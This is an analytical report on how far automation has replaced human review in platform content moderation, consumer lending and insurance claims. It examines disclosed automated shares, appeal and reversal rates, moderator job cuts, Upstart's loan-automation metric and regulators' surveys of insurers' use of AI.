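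The proactive rate can also fall while more decisions are automated. In January 2025, Meta cut back its automated scanning for less serious violations. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* quotes Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, as saying that scanning for everything had caused "too many mistakes". Social Media Today reported that by the third quarter, proactive detection of bullying and harassment had dropped by 20%. Over the same period, Meta was using large language models to take posts out of its review queues when it was sure they broke no rule. No person examined these decisions, and because the posts stay up, neither the proactive rate nor the EU database includes them.

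TikTok's figures come closer to measuring the share of removals that are automated. TikTok's *Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* (2022) explains that the company relies on automated moderation when its systems are highly confident that a video breaks the rules. One of the report's breakdowns covers only videos that moderators reviewed, which implies that nobody reviewed the others. Press coverage often confuses automated detection with automated removal. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) describes the 97.4% in one place as violations that automated systems detected, and in another as the contribution of automated enforcement to removals.

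TikTok also reports the share of removed videos that it found before any user complained. That share rose from nearly 96% in spring 2022 to 99.5% in spring 2026. Over the same period, the automated share of removals rose from 42% to 97%, so the detection rate is a poor measure of the shift to automation.

### TikTok's jump in early 2026

TikTok's totals also show how many removals it left to people. The Verge reported the 2022 figures, and news sites in several countries have reprinted more recent ones, including ICT Frame (*TikTok Q2 2025 Enforcement Report*), Business Cafe (*TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*) and IT-Online.

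| Quarter | Videos removed (millions) | By automation (millions) | Automated share | Remaining removals (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apr–June 2022 | 113 | 48 | 42% | 65 |
| Apr–June 2025 | 189.6 | 164.0 | 86% | 25.6 |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 175.3 | 152.6 | 87% | 22.7 |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 184.0 | 178.0 | 97% | 6.0 |
| Apr–June 2026 | 188.3 | 183.3 | 97% | 5.0 |

TikTok's removals not made by automation fell by almost three quarters between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that a separate US group took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026 and now publishes its own reports. If the worldwide totals no longer include the US, the two quarters don't cover the same countries, which could explain part of the fall. It could explain all of it only if American videos had made up about three quarters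 of the removals that people handled, which is hard to believe.

TikTok may also have changed what it counts as automation. Its description for spring 2026 covers "trend models and AI moderation". Human review has shrunk if AI now decides cases that moderators used to decide, but not if TikTok only reclassified existing processes as automated. The job cuts described below fit a real decline better, though they don't rule out reclassification.

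The worldwide series also casts doubt on TikTok's labels in the EU database, where the fully automated share was 92% in late 2023 and 91% in late 2025. TikTok's *Bringing even more transparency to how we protect our platform* (2024) put the worldwide share for summer 2024 at over 80%, "up 15%" on a year earlier. That implies about 65% in 2023 if the increase is in percentage points, or about 70% if it is relative. Either way, the worldwide share rose by some 20 points while the European share barely changed. The two shares cover different content, so both could be right, but the flat European share now seems weaker evidence of a stable process.

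TikTok's systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to Global Dating Insights' account of TikTok's EU transparency report for the second half of 2025. TikTok's report counted comments for the first time, so any difference from its earlier EU reports would partly reflect the change in what was counted.

### Meta's plan for its review queues

Meta has started to disclose how much of its content review AI does. In June 2026, it said the share was already 50% and would grow by the end of the year, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). The Financial Times reported a target of more than 90% by then, but only for specific content formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review*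 (2026) describes the method as rerouting requests for human review to large language models.

That description suggests that the 50% is a share of the work that used to go to people, not of all decisions. Meta's EU report for mid-2023 put automatic removals on Facebook at 94%. If the other six in every 100 reached a moderator and AI takes on half of those, the automated share rises only from 94% to 97%. If AI takes on 90% of them, the share reaches 99.4%. A chart of the automated share would show only a small rise, although people would be examining a tenth as many removals as before. When automation is already high, the human-reviewed share is more informative.

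### The spring of 2020

In March 2020, YouTube sent most of its reviewers home because of the pandemic and let software remove more videos without waiting for human review. It removed over 11.4 million videos between April and June, more than in any earlier quarter, according to The Verge's *YouTube took down more videos than ever last quarter* (2020). The first-quarter total was about 6.1 million.

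In a blog post that August, YouTube said it had knowingly accepted lower accuracy to catch more harmful videos. The number of appeals doubled, and the share that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. In September, the company told the Financial Times it was giving more of the work back to human moderators. By then, users had appealed about 320,000 of the spring removals and won about half.

Removals nearly doubled along with appeals, so users appealed a little under 3% of removals in both quarters. This makes it less likely that the success rate on appeal rose simply because a different group of people was appealing. If the people who appealed in spring were much like those who appealed in winter, YouTube was wrongly removing videos at roughly twice the earlier rate.

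YouTube also lowered the level of certainty its software needed before removing a video, so the episode shows the combined effect of that change and the shortage of reviewers. With the old threshold, the shortage might have led to fewer wrongful removals and more harmful videos left up.

YouTube's headline figure is the share of removed videos that software flagged first. It was 95% in the quarter when most reviewers were away and 96.5% in the report from early 2025, long after YouTube had begun bringing them back. Because the share was slightly higher with reviewers present than with them absent, it does not show how much human review takes place.

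The return of the reviewers shows that a company may reduce automation when it decides that the mistakes are too serious. It is less clear that a company would make the same choice now. Meta says that in its latest tests, its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when acting on content that breaks its rules, and found 10% more violations. Its employees told the Guardian that the systems often miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up, particularly in languages other than English. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports both accounts. They are compatible, because the average across all content could improve while results in smaller languages got worse.

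### Counting the moderators

The number of moderators is a second way to track human review. The largest platforms must describe their moderation teams, including their language skills, in half-yearly EU reports. In May 2024, the European Commission noted that X's team had shrunk by almost 20% since the company's previous report and that its coverage had fallen from 11 EU languages to seven.

Comparisons over longer periods are difficult. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* notes that the earlier reports varied widely in format and covered different periods. Only the reports from February and August 2026 follow the common template. Counts of moderators by language can also overlap, since one moderator may work in several languages.

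Announcements of job cuts are more recent, though less systematic:

| When | Company and place | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | TikTok, Germany | 150 |
| 2025 | TikTok, Netherlands | 300 |
| August 2025 | TikTok, London | 300 |
| 2025 | Telus, a contractor for Meta, Barcelona | 2,062 |
| July 2026 | TikTok, Ireland | 667 planned |
| August 2026 | TikTok's US company, Nashville | 250 |

*TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) gives TikTok's European figures and reports that the Irish cut amounted to 40% of the company's workforce there, mostly in the department responsible for moderation and safety. The Barcelona figure comes from *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (The Straits Times, 2026). TikTok's Nashville office closure affected moderation staff, according to *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees*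 (Hutchinson, 2026).

Not all of these cuts mean less human review. The Irish Times' *TikTok starts offering redundancy agreements to staff in Dublin* (2026) reports that TikTok is also creating 320 posts in Dublin, so the net loss there is about 300. TikTok described its 2026 cuts as a reorganization to centralize work in a few hubs and did not attribute them to AI, according to The Straits Times' *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (2026). Israel found that the platforms were moving some of the work to cheaper countries. Telus cited the end of its contract with Meta, and another contractor's staff may have taken over the same cases.

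Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta would soon use fewer outside vendors and rely on AI to detect and remove posts. By November, an employee was describing "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a Guardian article quoted in Heer's *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (2026).

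Even an exact headcount would leave out the workload. If *M* moderators each spend *h* hours a week on review and *N* cases reach them, the average time per case is

$$t = \frac{M \times h}{N}$$

If the number of cases stays the same, halving a team doubles each moderator's caseload and halves the time available for each case. But automation also reduces the number of cases that reach moderators. The number of removals that TikTok did not automate fell by about 80% between spring 2025 and spring 2026. If TikTok had cut its moderators by 40% over that year, each moderator would have had about a third as many removals to handle and could have spent three times as long on each. A staff cut alone therefore does not show whether moderators have less time for each case.

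The number of decisions per moderator would distinguish between these possibilities, so it is more informative than headcount alone. But TikTok's removal totals cover only part of *N*, because they exclude videos that moderators review and leave up. Even the full ratio would show only how much time moderators have for each decision, not how carefully they use it.

### Appeals as review after the fact

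Appeals are one of the main ways people come to review decisions that software made alone, though they don't lower the automated share. Article 20 of the Digital Services Act forbids platforms from settling users' complaints solely by automated means, and according to Google's FAQ, people review appeals against YouTube's removals.

The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million appealed decisions. Platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million.

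Users appeal only a small fraction of decisions. The EU database recently received 3.8 billion statements in six months. At that rate, it would receive about 15 billion in two years, and 165 million appeals would be about 1% of that total. Google Shopping's delisted products inflate the total, and sellers probably contest few of those removals, so the appeal rate for posts and videos is likely higher. On YouTube in 2020, it was still below 3%.

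The 30% is not an error rate for all decisions, because users choose which decisions to appeal. Let *a* be the share of decisions that users appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed and *u* the error rate among decisions that nobody appeals. If the reviewers who hear appeals are always right, the overall error rate is

$$e = a\,r + (1 - a)\,u$$

With *a* at 1% and *r* at 30%, the first term is 0.3%. The error rate *e* is therefore 0.3% if every unappealed decision was correct, and 30% if unappealed decisions were wrong as often as appealed ones. Appeals data alone can't narrow this range because they don't measure *u*. The true rate is presumably well inside it. People who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, which makes the error rate lower than 30%, but many people who were wrongly restricted never appeal, which makes it higher than 0.3%.

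Meta publishes a more direct measure, the share of its removals that were correct. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), this averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so about one removal in 12 was a mistake by Meta's own estimate. Meta's integrity reports also give a much lower error rate for late 2025, with less than 0.1% of all content removed wrongly, but the denominator includes the hundreds of billions of posts on which Meta took no action.

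In an April 2026 statement, TikTok (2026) presented the share of removed videos that it later reinstated, under 5%, as data on the accuracy of its moderation. That share is close to *a* × *r*. Using it to measure accuracy is the opposite mistake to reading 30% as an error rate, because it assumes that every removal TikTok did not reinstate was correct.

Outside appeal bodies reverse platforms' decisions even more often. According to the Commission, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe, one such body, disagreed with platforms in 59% of the disputes from April 2025 to March 2026 in which it could examine the content. The rate was 52% for content that platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up. Users who seek an outside ruling are unusually persistent, so their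 cases are even less typical than ordinary appeals.

TikTok reinstated 3.9% of the videos it removed in spring 2025 and 3.3% a year later, while the automated share of removals rose from 86% to 97%. This is mildly reassuring, because a wave of new mistakes would probably have led to more successful appeals, as it did at YouTube in 2020. But the reinstatement rate would also fall if users had become less willing to appeal or TikTok had become stricter about reinstating videos. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of appeals and the number that succeeded in each quarter.

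## Lenders' figures on automated loan decisions

Platforms rarely say what a person must do for a decision to count as human. Upstart, an American online lending marketplace, does, and it has reported the automated share of its loans since it prepared to list on the stock market in 2020. That share rose from about two thirds to about nine tenths and has barely moved since 2024. By contrast, a human underwriter usually still signs off on American mortgages, even though software has assessed applications since the 1990s.

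### From application to funding

Suppose a man asks for an $8,000 personal loan on Upstart's website. He enters his income and employer and agrees to a credit check. Upstart's model then estimates how likely he is to default or repay early in each month of the loan, using what the company says are more than 3,000 variables. Software compares the result with a partner bank's credit policy and either offers him a rate or refuses him, without an employee needing to see his application.

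If the applicant accepts the offer, software checks their identity, income and employment and looks for signs of fraud. A person is most likely to step in at this stage. For example, if the applicant's payslip doesn't match their bank deposits, an employee may examine the documents or ask for more.

Some lenders also let staff make exceptions, either approving an applicant who falls just outside the rules or refusing one who meets them. An exception is fully a human credit decision because the employee changes the outcome the software would have produced.

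According to Upstart's application to the US consumer finance regulator (Upstart, 2020), an approved borrower gets a promissory note and a final statement of the loan's cost, while a refused applicant gets an adverse action notice giving the reasons. The last step is signing, which a borrower can do online for a personal loan without dealing with anyone. A loan secured on a house may need a notary, and a car loan often involves a dealer.

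An employee who checks a payslip reviews part of the case but may have no say over the approval cut-off or the interest rate. A lender could therefore have employees verify a third of its loans and still leave every credit decision to software.

### Upstart's series

Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly filing, defines the "Percentage of Loans Fully Automated" as loans originated from end to end with "no human involvement required by the Company", divided by all loans originated in the same period. For personal loans, "end to end" means from the first rate request to the funding of the loan.

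| Period | Fully automated |
|---|---|
| Up to April 2019 | 67% |
| 2021 | 69% |
| Oct–Dec 2023 | 89% |
| Jan–Sept 2024 | 90% in each quarter |
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 91% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 92% in both quarters |
| July–Sept 2025 | 91% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 91% in both quarters |

The 2019 figure comes second-hand from Harvard (2019) and may be a share of all lending up to that date rather than of a single period's lending. The 2021 figure is from Upstart's *2021 Annual Report*. The quarterly figures up to September 2025 are from Stock Analysis' *Upstart Holdings Operating Metrics* (2026), which takes them from company documents.

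Nearly all of the rise came between 2021 and the end of 2023. Upstart's lending fell 59% in 2023, according to Stock Analysis, as interest rates rose and investors became less willing to fund loans. This decline could have raised the automated share without any improvement in the software, if the applicants who dropped out were the ones whose documents needed checking. But lending then grew from $4.7 billion in 2023 to $9.9 billion in the year to September 2025, and the automated share didn't fall. Better automation of the checks is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the rise.

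The automated share has stayed flat since then, but the number of loans that people handle has grown substantially. Upstart (2026) reports 425,356 loans in the first quarter of 2026, up from 240,706 a year earlier, while the automated share slipped from 92% to 91%. The number of loans handled by people at Upstart therefore roughly doubled, from about 19,000 (8%) to about 38,000 (9%).

Upstart's spending on verifying borrowers and servicing their loans, which is mostly staff pay, rose by 38% over the same year, from $34.5 million to $47.5 million, while loans grew by 77%. Employees may have spent less time on each case they checked, but the spending total isn't enough to confirm this because it also includes the cost of collecting payments on older loans.

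### A definition that has changed

In its 2020 prospectus, Upstart counted loans originated "with no human involvement". In later versions, it counted those with "no human involvement required by the Company". The added words narrow what counts as human involvement. They exclude involvement by anyone outside Upstart, and they might also exclude an employee looking at a file when the process didn't require it.

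Upstart has also changed the endpoint it uses to measure automation. For the third quarter of 2025, it measured car loans up to the signing of the loan agreement. From the following quarter, it measured car loans and home equity lines of credit, which let homeowners borrow against their house as needed, only up to approval. Upstart explained in its filing that local rules and other outside requirements can make human action necessary before the money is paid out. It did not adjust its earlier figures because it judged the effect immaterial. However, its website still gives the older definition, based on signing, for its spring 2026 figure.

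In April 2026 Upstart launched Cash Line, a revolving line of credit, and left it out of the measure. A customer can draw on the same line many times after one approval, so counting each draw as an automated loan would have inflated the share. The exclusion is sensible, but a growing part of Upstart's lending may fall outside the measure as a result.

None of these changes seems large enough to explain the rise from 69% to 89%, most of which probably happened while personal loans dominated the business. They matter more for the period since 2024, when the share has moved by only one percentage point.

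### The banks behind the loans

Partner banks and credit unions are the legal lenders for most loans on Upstart's marketplace. A document published by the SEC, the US stock market regulator, describes Upstart as providing banks with an application system, risk underwriting and verification of borrowers' information. If a partner bank employee reviewed a file before the bank issued the loan, the loan could still count as fully automated, because nobody at Upstart was involved.

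It is hard to say how often bank staff review applications made through Upstart. The main purpose of the service is to let a bank respond to an application at any hour, so routine staff review seems unlikely for small personal loans. Upstart says lenders keep complete control over their credit policy, but setting a policy doesn't involve reviewing individual applicants.

The gap may soon narrow. Upstart applied for a national bank charter in March 2026. Pape (2026), in *Who loses when Upstart becomes its own lender?*, reports that the new bank would become the main originator, replacing the partner banks as lenders of record. "The Company" in Upstart's filings includes its subsidiaries, so if Upstart owns the bank and consolidates it in its accounts, review by the bank's staff would start to count. The automated share could then fall even if people examined as many loans as before.

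### Applications that never become loans

The larger problem is that Upstart divides by the number of loans originated, so its series leaves out applicants the company refused and those who turned down an offer or gave up partway through.

Most rate requests at Upstart do not lead to a loan. Its conversion rate, the share of genuine rate requests that end in a loan, was 18.5% in the first quarter of 2026. Upstart made 425,356 loans that quarter, which implies about 2.3 million requests, of which about 1.9 million produced no loan. The automated share of all requests would be 17% if people had reviewed every request that produced no loan, and 98% if they had reviewed none of them. The true share must be close to 98%, since reviewing millions of requests a year would take an enormous staff, and most people who ask for a rate and go no further have given an employee nothing to review.

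For applicants who reach verification, the bias probably runs the other way. Suppose 100 people accept an offer. Software clears 70 of them at once, and employees ask the other 30 for documents. If 63 of the first group and 15 of the second complete the process, 63 of the 78 loans, or 81%, count as automated, although software cleared only 70% of the applicants. People who have to find a payslip and wait for an answer are more likely to give up, and each one who does raises the published percentage. Upstart says in its filing that its conversion rate depends partly on how far it can automate its loans.

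The figures also exclude all refusals, including those made after a document check. For anyone worried about unreviewed refusals, this is the most important omission. The published 91% is a share of approvals that borrowers accepted, so it doesn't directly show whether a person or an automated system turned down the other applicants.

Upstart plans to stop reporting its conversion rate after the 2026 financial year, saying the rate no longer reflects how the business performs. Readers will still get the automated share, but they will no longer have the published rate needed to estimate, even roughly as above, how many requests ended without a loan.

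### Smaller loans, cars and houses

The share of Upstart's loans that are fully automated varies by product. In the last quarter of 2023, it was 80% for small-dollar loans, compared with 89% for all loans (Upstart, 2024). Small-dollar loans may need more checking because Upstart offers them to people with weaker credit, whose income and identity may be harder to confirm, and because a lender earns little profit on a small loan to offset losses from fraud.

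Home loans are much less automated. On the *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), Upstart's chief executive, Paul Gu, said that more than a quarter of the company's home loans were fully automated in the first quarter of 2026. Getting from application to signing took six days on average, compared with roughly 40 days for the industry and nine days for Upstart's home loans in late 2023. The six-day average suggests that much of the remaining delay lies in steps that software can't finish by itself. Upstart now counts automation of home loans only up to approval, so people may have worked even on the fully automated loans before the borrower received any money.

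Upstart's definition also doesn't take into account the work of dealership employees, so a car loan can count as fully automated even if an employee enters the application, discusses the offer and arranges the signing. In early 2026, about a quarter of Upstart's dealership loans used remote signatures, so most of the others presumably still involved signing in person.

A change in the mix of products could explain the whole drop in Upstart's overall automated share from 92% to 91% in 2026, even if automation rose in home loans and held steady elsewhere. Upstart's home lending grew by 250% in a year and its car lending by more than 300%. If one percentage point of all loans shifts from a product that is 92% automated to one that is 26% automated, the overall share falls by about two thirds of a point. Upstart doesn't regularly publish automation figures for each product, so outsiders can't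 check this explanation.

### Mortgages and the underwriter's signature

Software was assessing American mortgage applications long before Upstart existed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many of the country's mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting systems in 1995. These systems produce a recommendation, which the lender acts on.

A loan officer using Fannie Mae's system, Desktop Underwriter, enters the applicant's income, savings and debts and the details of the property. The system adds a credit report and returns a result within minutes. "Approve/Eligible" means the credit risk is acceptable and the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules for purchase. "Refer with Caution" means the application falls short of the standard. The result also lists conditions the lender must meet, such as collecting recent payslips or bank statements.

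The lender's underwriter then checks whether the documents support what the loan officer entered, and approves the loan, asks for more evidence or refuses. The underwriter can refuse an application that the system approved, for instance because the income was overstated or the lender's own rules are stricter. A poor result from the system doesn't always lead to refusal. If the result is "refer" for a loan insured by the Federal Housing Administration, an underwriter must assess the credit risk by hand.

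Nearly every such mortgage gets at least nominal review, in the sense used earlier for the bank clerk. How much the underwriter adds once the system has approved the file is still an open question.

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA) of 1975 requires most mortgage lenders to report each application, including those they refused and those the applicant withdrew, so the data include the denominator that Upstart's series lacks. Since 2018, lenders have also had to report which automated underwriting systems they used and what results the systems returned. Regulators can see both, but the public version includes only the systems' names and omits the results to protect applicants' privacy.

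Even the full data have no field for human review. An approved application would have the same entries for the system, the result and the outcome whether an underwriter studied it for an afternoon or clicked through it in a few minutes.

When a lender refuses an application that the system recommended approving, a person may have overruled the system, but the lender's own software may also have applied a stricter rule. Agreement is even less informative, since a careful underwriter and one who rubber-stamps recommendations would both approve most of the applications that the system approves.

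Researchers with access to the confidential results have used them mainly to study discrimination. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, found that credit scores, debts and other recorded risk factors explained most of the difference in refusal rates between white and minority applicants. A gap of one to two percentage points remained, at least some of it due to risk factors missing from the data. This suggests that lenders' final decisions mostly follow the same kinds of risk that the software weighs. The finding doesn't show whether underwriters reached those decisions by reading the files or by following the software's recommendation.

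### Figures from other countries

Lenders outside the United States seldom publish figures as regularly as Upstart does. MYbank, a Chinese online bank that lends to small businesses, advertises a "3-1-0" process, with three minutes to apply, one second to decide and zero human intervention. That would mean an automated share of 100% for the loans it covers. But the slogan describes how the product is meant to work, and it doesn't include a count of applications that staff examined because of suspected fraud or missing information.

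Evidence about refusals elsewhere is mostly indirect, such as the German court's finding that banks nearly always refuse consumers whose SCHUFA score is too low. Official surveys tend to count something other than loans. The Bank of England's survey of financial firms, for example, counts uses of AI. Upstart's 91% comes from one American company that built its business around automation, so it is not a sound estimate for consumer lending in general, in the United States or abroad.

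### Human against automated underwriting

Upstart's loans can't show whether human review improves lending, because people handle the cases that software couldn't clear. Those borrowers would probably default more often whoever approved them. A fair comparison requires randomly assigning similar applications to people or software.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports an experiment in which a lender randomly assigned about 140,000 car loan applications to human or automated underwriting. The loans underwritten by software defaulted 6.8% less often and earned 10.2% more profit per loan. The default figure is relative, so if 20 in every 100 human-underwritten loans had defaulted, between 18 and 19 in every 100 software-underwritten loans would have. The software also set higher interest rates, so the extra profit did not come only from picking safer borrowers.

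The advantage was larger for complex loans and where the human underwriter's interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. The first result is surprising, since lenders usually defend human review by arguing that unusual cases need judgement. The second is easier to understand, because an underwriter who deals with the same car dealers every week may find it awkward to keep refusing their customers, a pressure that doesn't affect software.

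An older comparison, *Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002), supports the same conclusion. It found that Freddie Mac's system predicted defaults more accurately than manual underwriters did, and that this accuracy allowed more approvals, especially among underserved borrowers. The research came from Freddie Mac, which had an interest in the result, but the later randomized experiment makes it more believable.

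In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) studied trade credit, which lets a business's customers pay later. They gave a random group of lenders a slider to adjust the credit assessment that software had produced. Credit risk fell more in those lenders' portfolios than in the portfolios of lenders who couldn't make adjustments, probably because suppliers have information about their customers that the model lacks, such as a lost contract or a new owner.

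These findings are compatible because the car-loan experiment replaced the human underwriter with software, while the trade-credit experiment let a person correct the software's output. A supplier also gets to know its customers over years, whereas someone checking an online personal loan has only the applicant's uploaded documents and perhaps ten minutes. Human discretion should be most useful where reviewers have information of their own, which has become less common in most consumer lending.

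### What has moved and what has stalled

Lenders automated the credit decision on small unsecured loans long ago. About two thirds of Upstart's loans were already fully automated in 2019, and that figure understates how much software decided, because it excludes any loan for which an employee checked even one document. Software may well have made close to all of the credit decisions that year.

The share of loans verified without human review rose most between 2021 and 2023 and has since levelled off. Upstart may have reached a practical limit in personal loans, because the cases employees still review involve suspected fraud or documents that don't match, and a wrong approval costs far more than a few minutes of an employee's time.

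The automated share of home lending is still rising from a low base. Upstart now approves more than a quarter of its home loans without staff involvement, in a market where the typical loan takes weeks and involves several people. How far the share can rise depends partly on local signing rules and on how lenders value and check the property, not just on better credit models.

In ordinary mortgages, software recommends a decision and an underwriter signs it, a formal division of work that has hardly changed in thirty years. The underwriter's task has changed more. Since 2016, Fannie Mae has let lenders confirm income, savings and employment electronically, which leaves fewer documents for a person to compare. Neither the HMDA data nor a lender's own count of reviewed loans would show that change.

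## Insurance claims data and the dispute over automated denials

American health insurers stopped having people review most claims years ago, whereas an underwriter signs nearly every mortgage decision. By 2009, software was settling three quarters of health insurance claims, according to the insurers' trade association. That figure includes both payments and refusals. The public dispute since 2023 has been about refusals, for which there are much poorer data.

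### How software settles a claim

Suppose a clinic X-rays a patient's knee. Its billing staff send the insurer a claim made up mostly of codes: one for the diagnosis, one for the X-ray, the patient's membership number, the date and the clinic's charge. The insurer's claims system then works through a list of rules. It checks that the patient was insured on that date, that the clinic hasn't already billed for the same X-ray, and that the plan covers an X-ray for this diagnosis. If the claim passes, the system looks up the price the insurer has agreed with the clinic, subtracts the patient's share and pays the rest.

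The system can also refuse the claim, for example because the patient's cover lapsed the month before. Or it might *pend* the claim, which means setting it aside for a claims examiner, because a code is missing or the bill is unusually large. *Auto-adjudication* means that software handles the claim from receipt to outcome without an examiner, whether the claim is paid or refused.

*Prior authorization* is a separate decision made before treatment. A doctor asks the insurer to agree to pay for an operation or a scan, and the insurer may refuse because it thinks the patient doesn't need it. Insurers call this a question of *medical necessity*. Answering it usually takes more than billing codes, so most people expect a clinician to be involved.

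### The AHIP series

The longest series on automatic claims decisions comes from America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP), the insurers' trade association. Managed Healthcare Executive, a trade magazine, reported that insurers adjudicated 37% of claims automatically in 2002, 75% in 2009 and 79% in 2011. The systems applied rules written by insurers' staff, without modern AI, and could process only claims submitted in machine-readable form.

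Electronic filing grew just as quickly. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Electronic claims offer faster receipt, processing*, providers filed 44% of claims electronically in 2002 and 94% in 2011. If we assume that software settled only electronic claims, we can work out what share of those it settled:

| Year | Filed electronically | Adjudicated automatically | Automatic share of electronic claims |
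|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 44% | 37% | 84% |
| 2009 | 82% | 75% | 91% |
| 2011 | 94% | 79% | 84% |

On this assumption, the automatic share of electronic claims was the same at the start and end of the period. The whole rise from 37% to 79% would then come from electronic claims replacing paper ones. The assumption is too strict, since insurers scanned some paper claims and ran them through the same systems. Still, the result suggests that doctors' offices buying billing software reduced examiners' role more than any improvement in the insurers' rules did.

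Insurers had a clear reason to encourage automatic adjudication. In 2011 an automatically adjudicated claim cost 99 cents to process and a pended one $3.99. AHIP's survey covered more than 453 million claims, so each percentage point of claims that moved from pended to automatic would have saved about $14 million.

The costs also show that the 21% of claims that software didn't settle alone did not all get the same attention. If each had cost $3.99, the average claim would have cost $1.62, but AHIP put the average at $1.36. That average would fit if about 12% of claims were pended and the rest cost 99 cents. Employees therefore probably finished some of the 21% quickly, and examiners may have investigated closer to one in eight of all claims than one in five.

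AHIP did not follow a fixed group of insurers. According to American Medical News (2006), the association's 2005 survey covered 26 plans and about 25 million claims, a small fraction of the later total, and excluded Medicare and Medicaid, the government programmes for older and poorer Americans. Insurers put on hold or returned 14% of those claims. AHIP did not report how many they denied, so the automated share of denials can't be calculated from that survey.

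The CAQH Index, a later source on claims processing, counts how many transactions the industry conducts electronically, partly electronically or by hand (CAQH, 2024). CAQH is a non-profit group that works on health insurance paperwork. An electronic claim can still go to an examiner, so the Index can't extend the AHIP series. The 79% from 2011 is also a poor guide to the present, because insurers now have software that can read medical records. The rule-based systems could not read these records, and examiners often needed to see them.

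### Lemonade's two figures

Lemonade, an American company that sells home, pet and car insurance through an app, says in its annual report for 2025 that it automated roughly 55% of its claims, which is closer to the AHIP figure. It also says that its claims bot took 96% of customers' initial reports of what happened.

The 96% figure is the share of first reports taken by Lemonade's bot. A customer can report a stolen bicycle to the bot and then wait for an employee to decide whether to pay, so the figure, like the platforms' detection rates, doesn't show how many decisions were made without human review. The bot already took nearly all first reports when Lemonade published its prospectus in 2020, so the figure has had almost no room to rise since.

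The share of claims that software settles has changed much more. In the prospectus, Lemonade said the bot resolved about a third of claims, paying or declining them without human intervention. If "automated" means the same thing in the 2025 report, the share rose by about 20 points in five years.

Some of that rise could come from a change in the kinds of claims Lemonade receives. In 2020 it mainly insured the homes and belongings of renters and owners, and it started selling pet insurance that summer. Pet owners make frequent small claims with a vet's invoice attached, which are much easier to check than a claim for a burst pipe. Lemonade doesn't break down the 55% by product in a way that would show whether this explains the rise. The automated claims are probably also the smaller ones, in which case people still review well over half of the money Lemonade pays out.

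Lemonade has given conflicting accounts of how it refuses claims. In 2021 it boasted on Twitter that its software looked for signs of fraud in the videos customers record when making a claim. After an angry response, it said it had never let AI decline claims automatically. That is hard to reconcile with its prospectus, unless Lemonade doesn't count a simple rule, such as refusing a claim for less than the customer's excess, as AI.

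### What the insurance commissioners asked

To find out more, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the US states coordinate insurance regulation, has surveyed four parts of the industry. Such questionnaires are usually voluntary, but states ran these under their powers to examine insurers' conduct. They kept each company's answers confidential. The totals below come from NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the numbers of states come from Cole, Fier and Marzen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation*.

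| Insurance | Results published | States | Insurers | Use, plan to use or explore AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | December 2022 | 9 | 193 | 88% |
| Home | August 2023 | 10 | 194 | 70% |
| Life | December 2023 | 14 | 161 | 58% |
| Health | May 2025 | 16 | 93 | 92% |

These four figures don't form a series because the definition of AI changed between surveys, as Humphreys (2025) points out in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. The life and health surveys counted generalized linear models, a family of statistical methods that insurers have used for decades, while the car and home surveys left them out. Sources also differ on what the 84% figure for health insurers measures. Cole and colleagues give it as the share that use, plan to use or are exploring AI, but in NAIC's own results it is the share already using it.

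These surveys also differ from the AHIP series in what they counted. NAIC asked about AI, which it defined as systems that find patterns without a person having programmed the result, whether or not those systems automated anything. It treated fixed rules as ordinary algorithms, so the software that settled 79% of health claims in 2011 would mostly fall outside the survey. AHIP included that software because it counted all automation, with or without AI.

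NAIC asked insurers what they used their models for. Hilton's *NAIC survey* (2023) reports that 96 car insurers used AI as a source of information for claims adjusters, 50 used it to set settlement amounts, nine used it to approve claims, and none used it to deny them. Some life insurers reported using AI to advise staff, and others reported using it to automate tasks fully, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested*.

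The health survey went further and asked separately about approving and denying prior authorizations. These are the numbers of insurers that used AI for each purpose, planned to, or were exploring it:

| | Individual plans | Small employers | Large employers | Student plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers selling the plans | 76 | 67 | 66 | 18 |
| AI to approve | 52 | 47 | 45 | 14 |
| AI to deny | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

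In NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, 52 companies were at least interested in AI for approvals in their individual plans, and 29 of them had it in production. Nine were at least interested in AI for denials, and four of them had it in production. One company explained that it had designed its model to approve a request automatically or pass it to a human in the normal way, and never to deny one.

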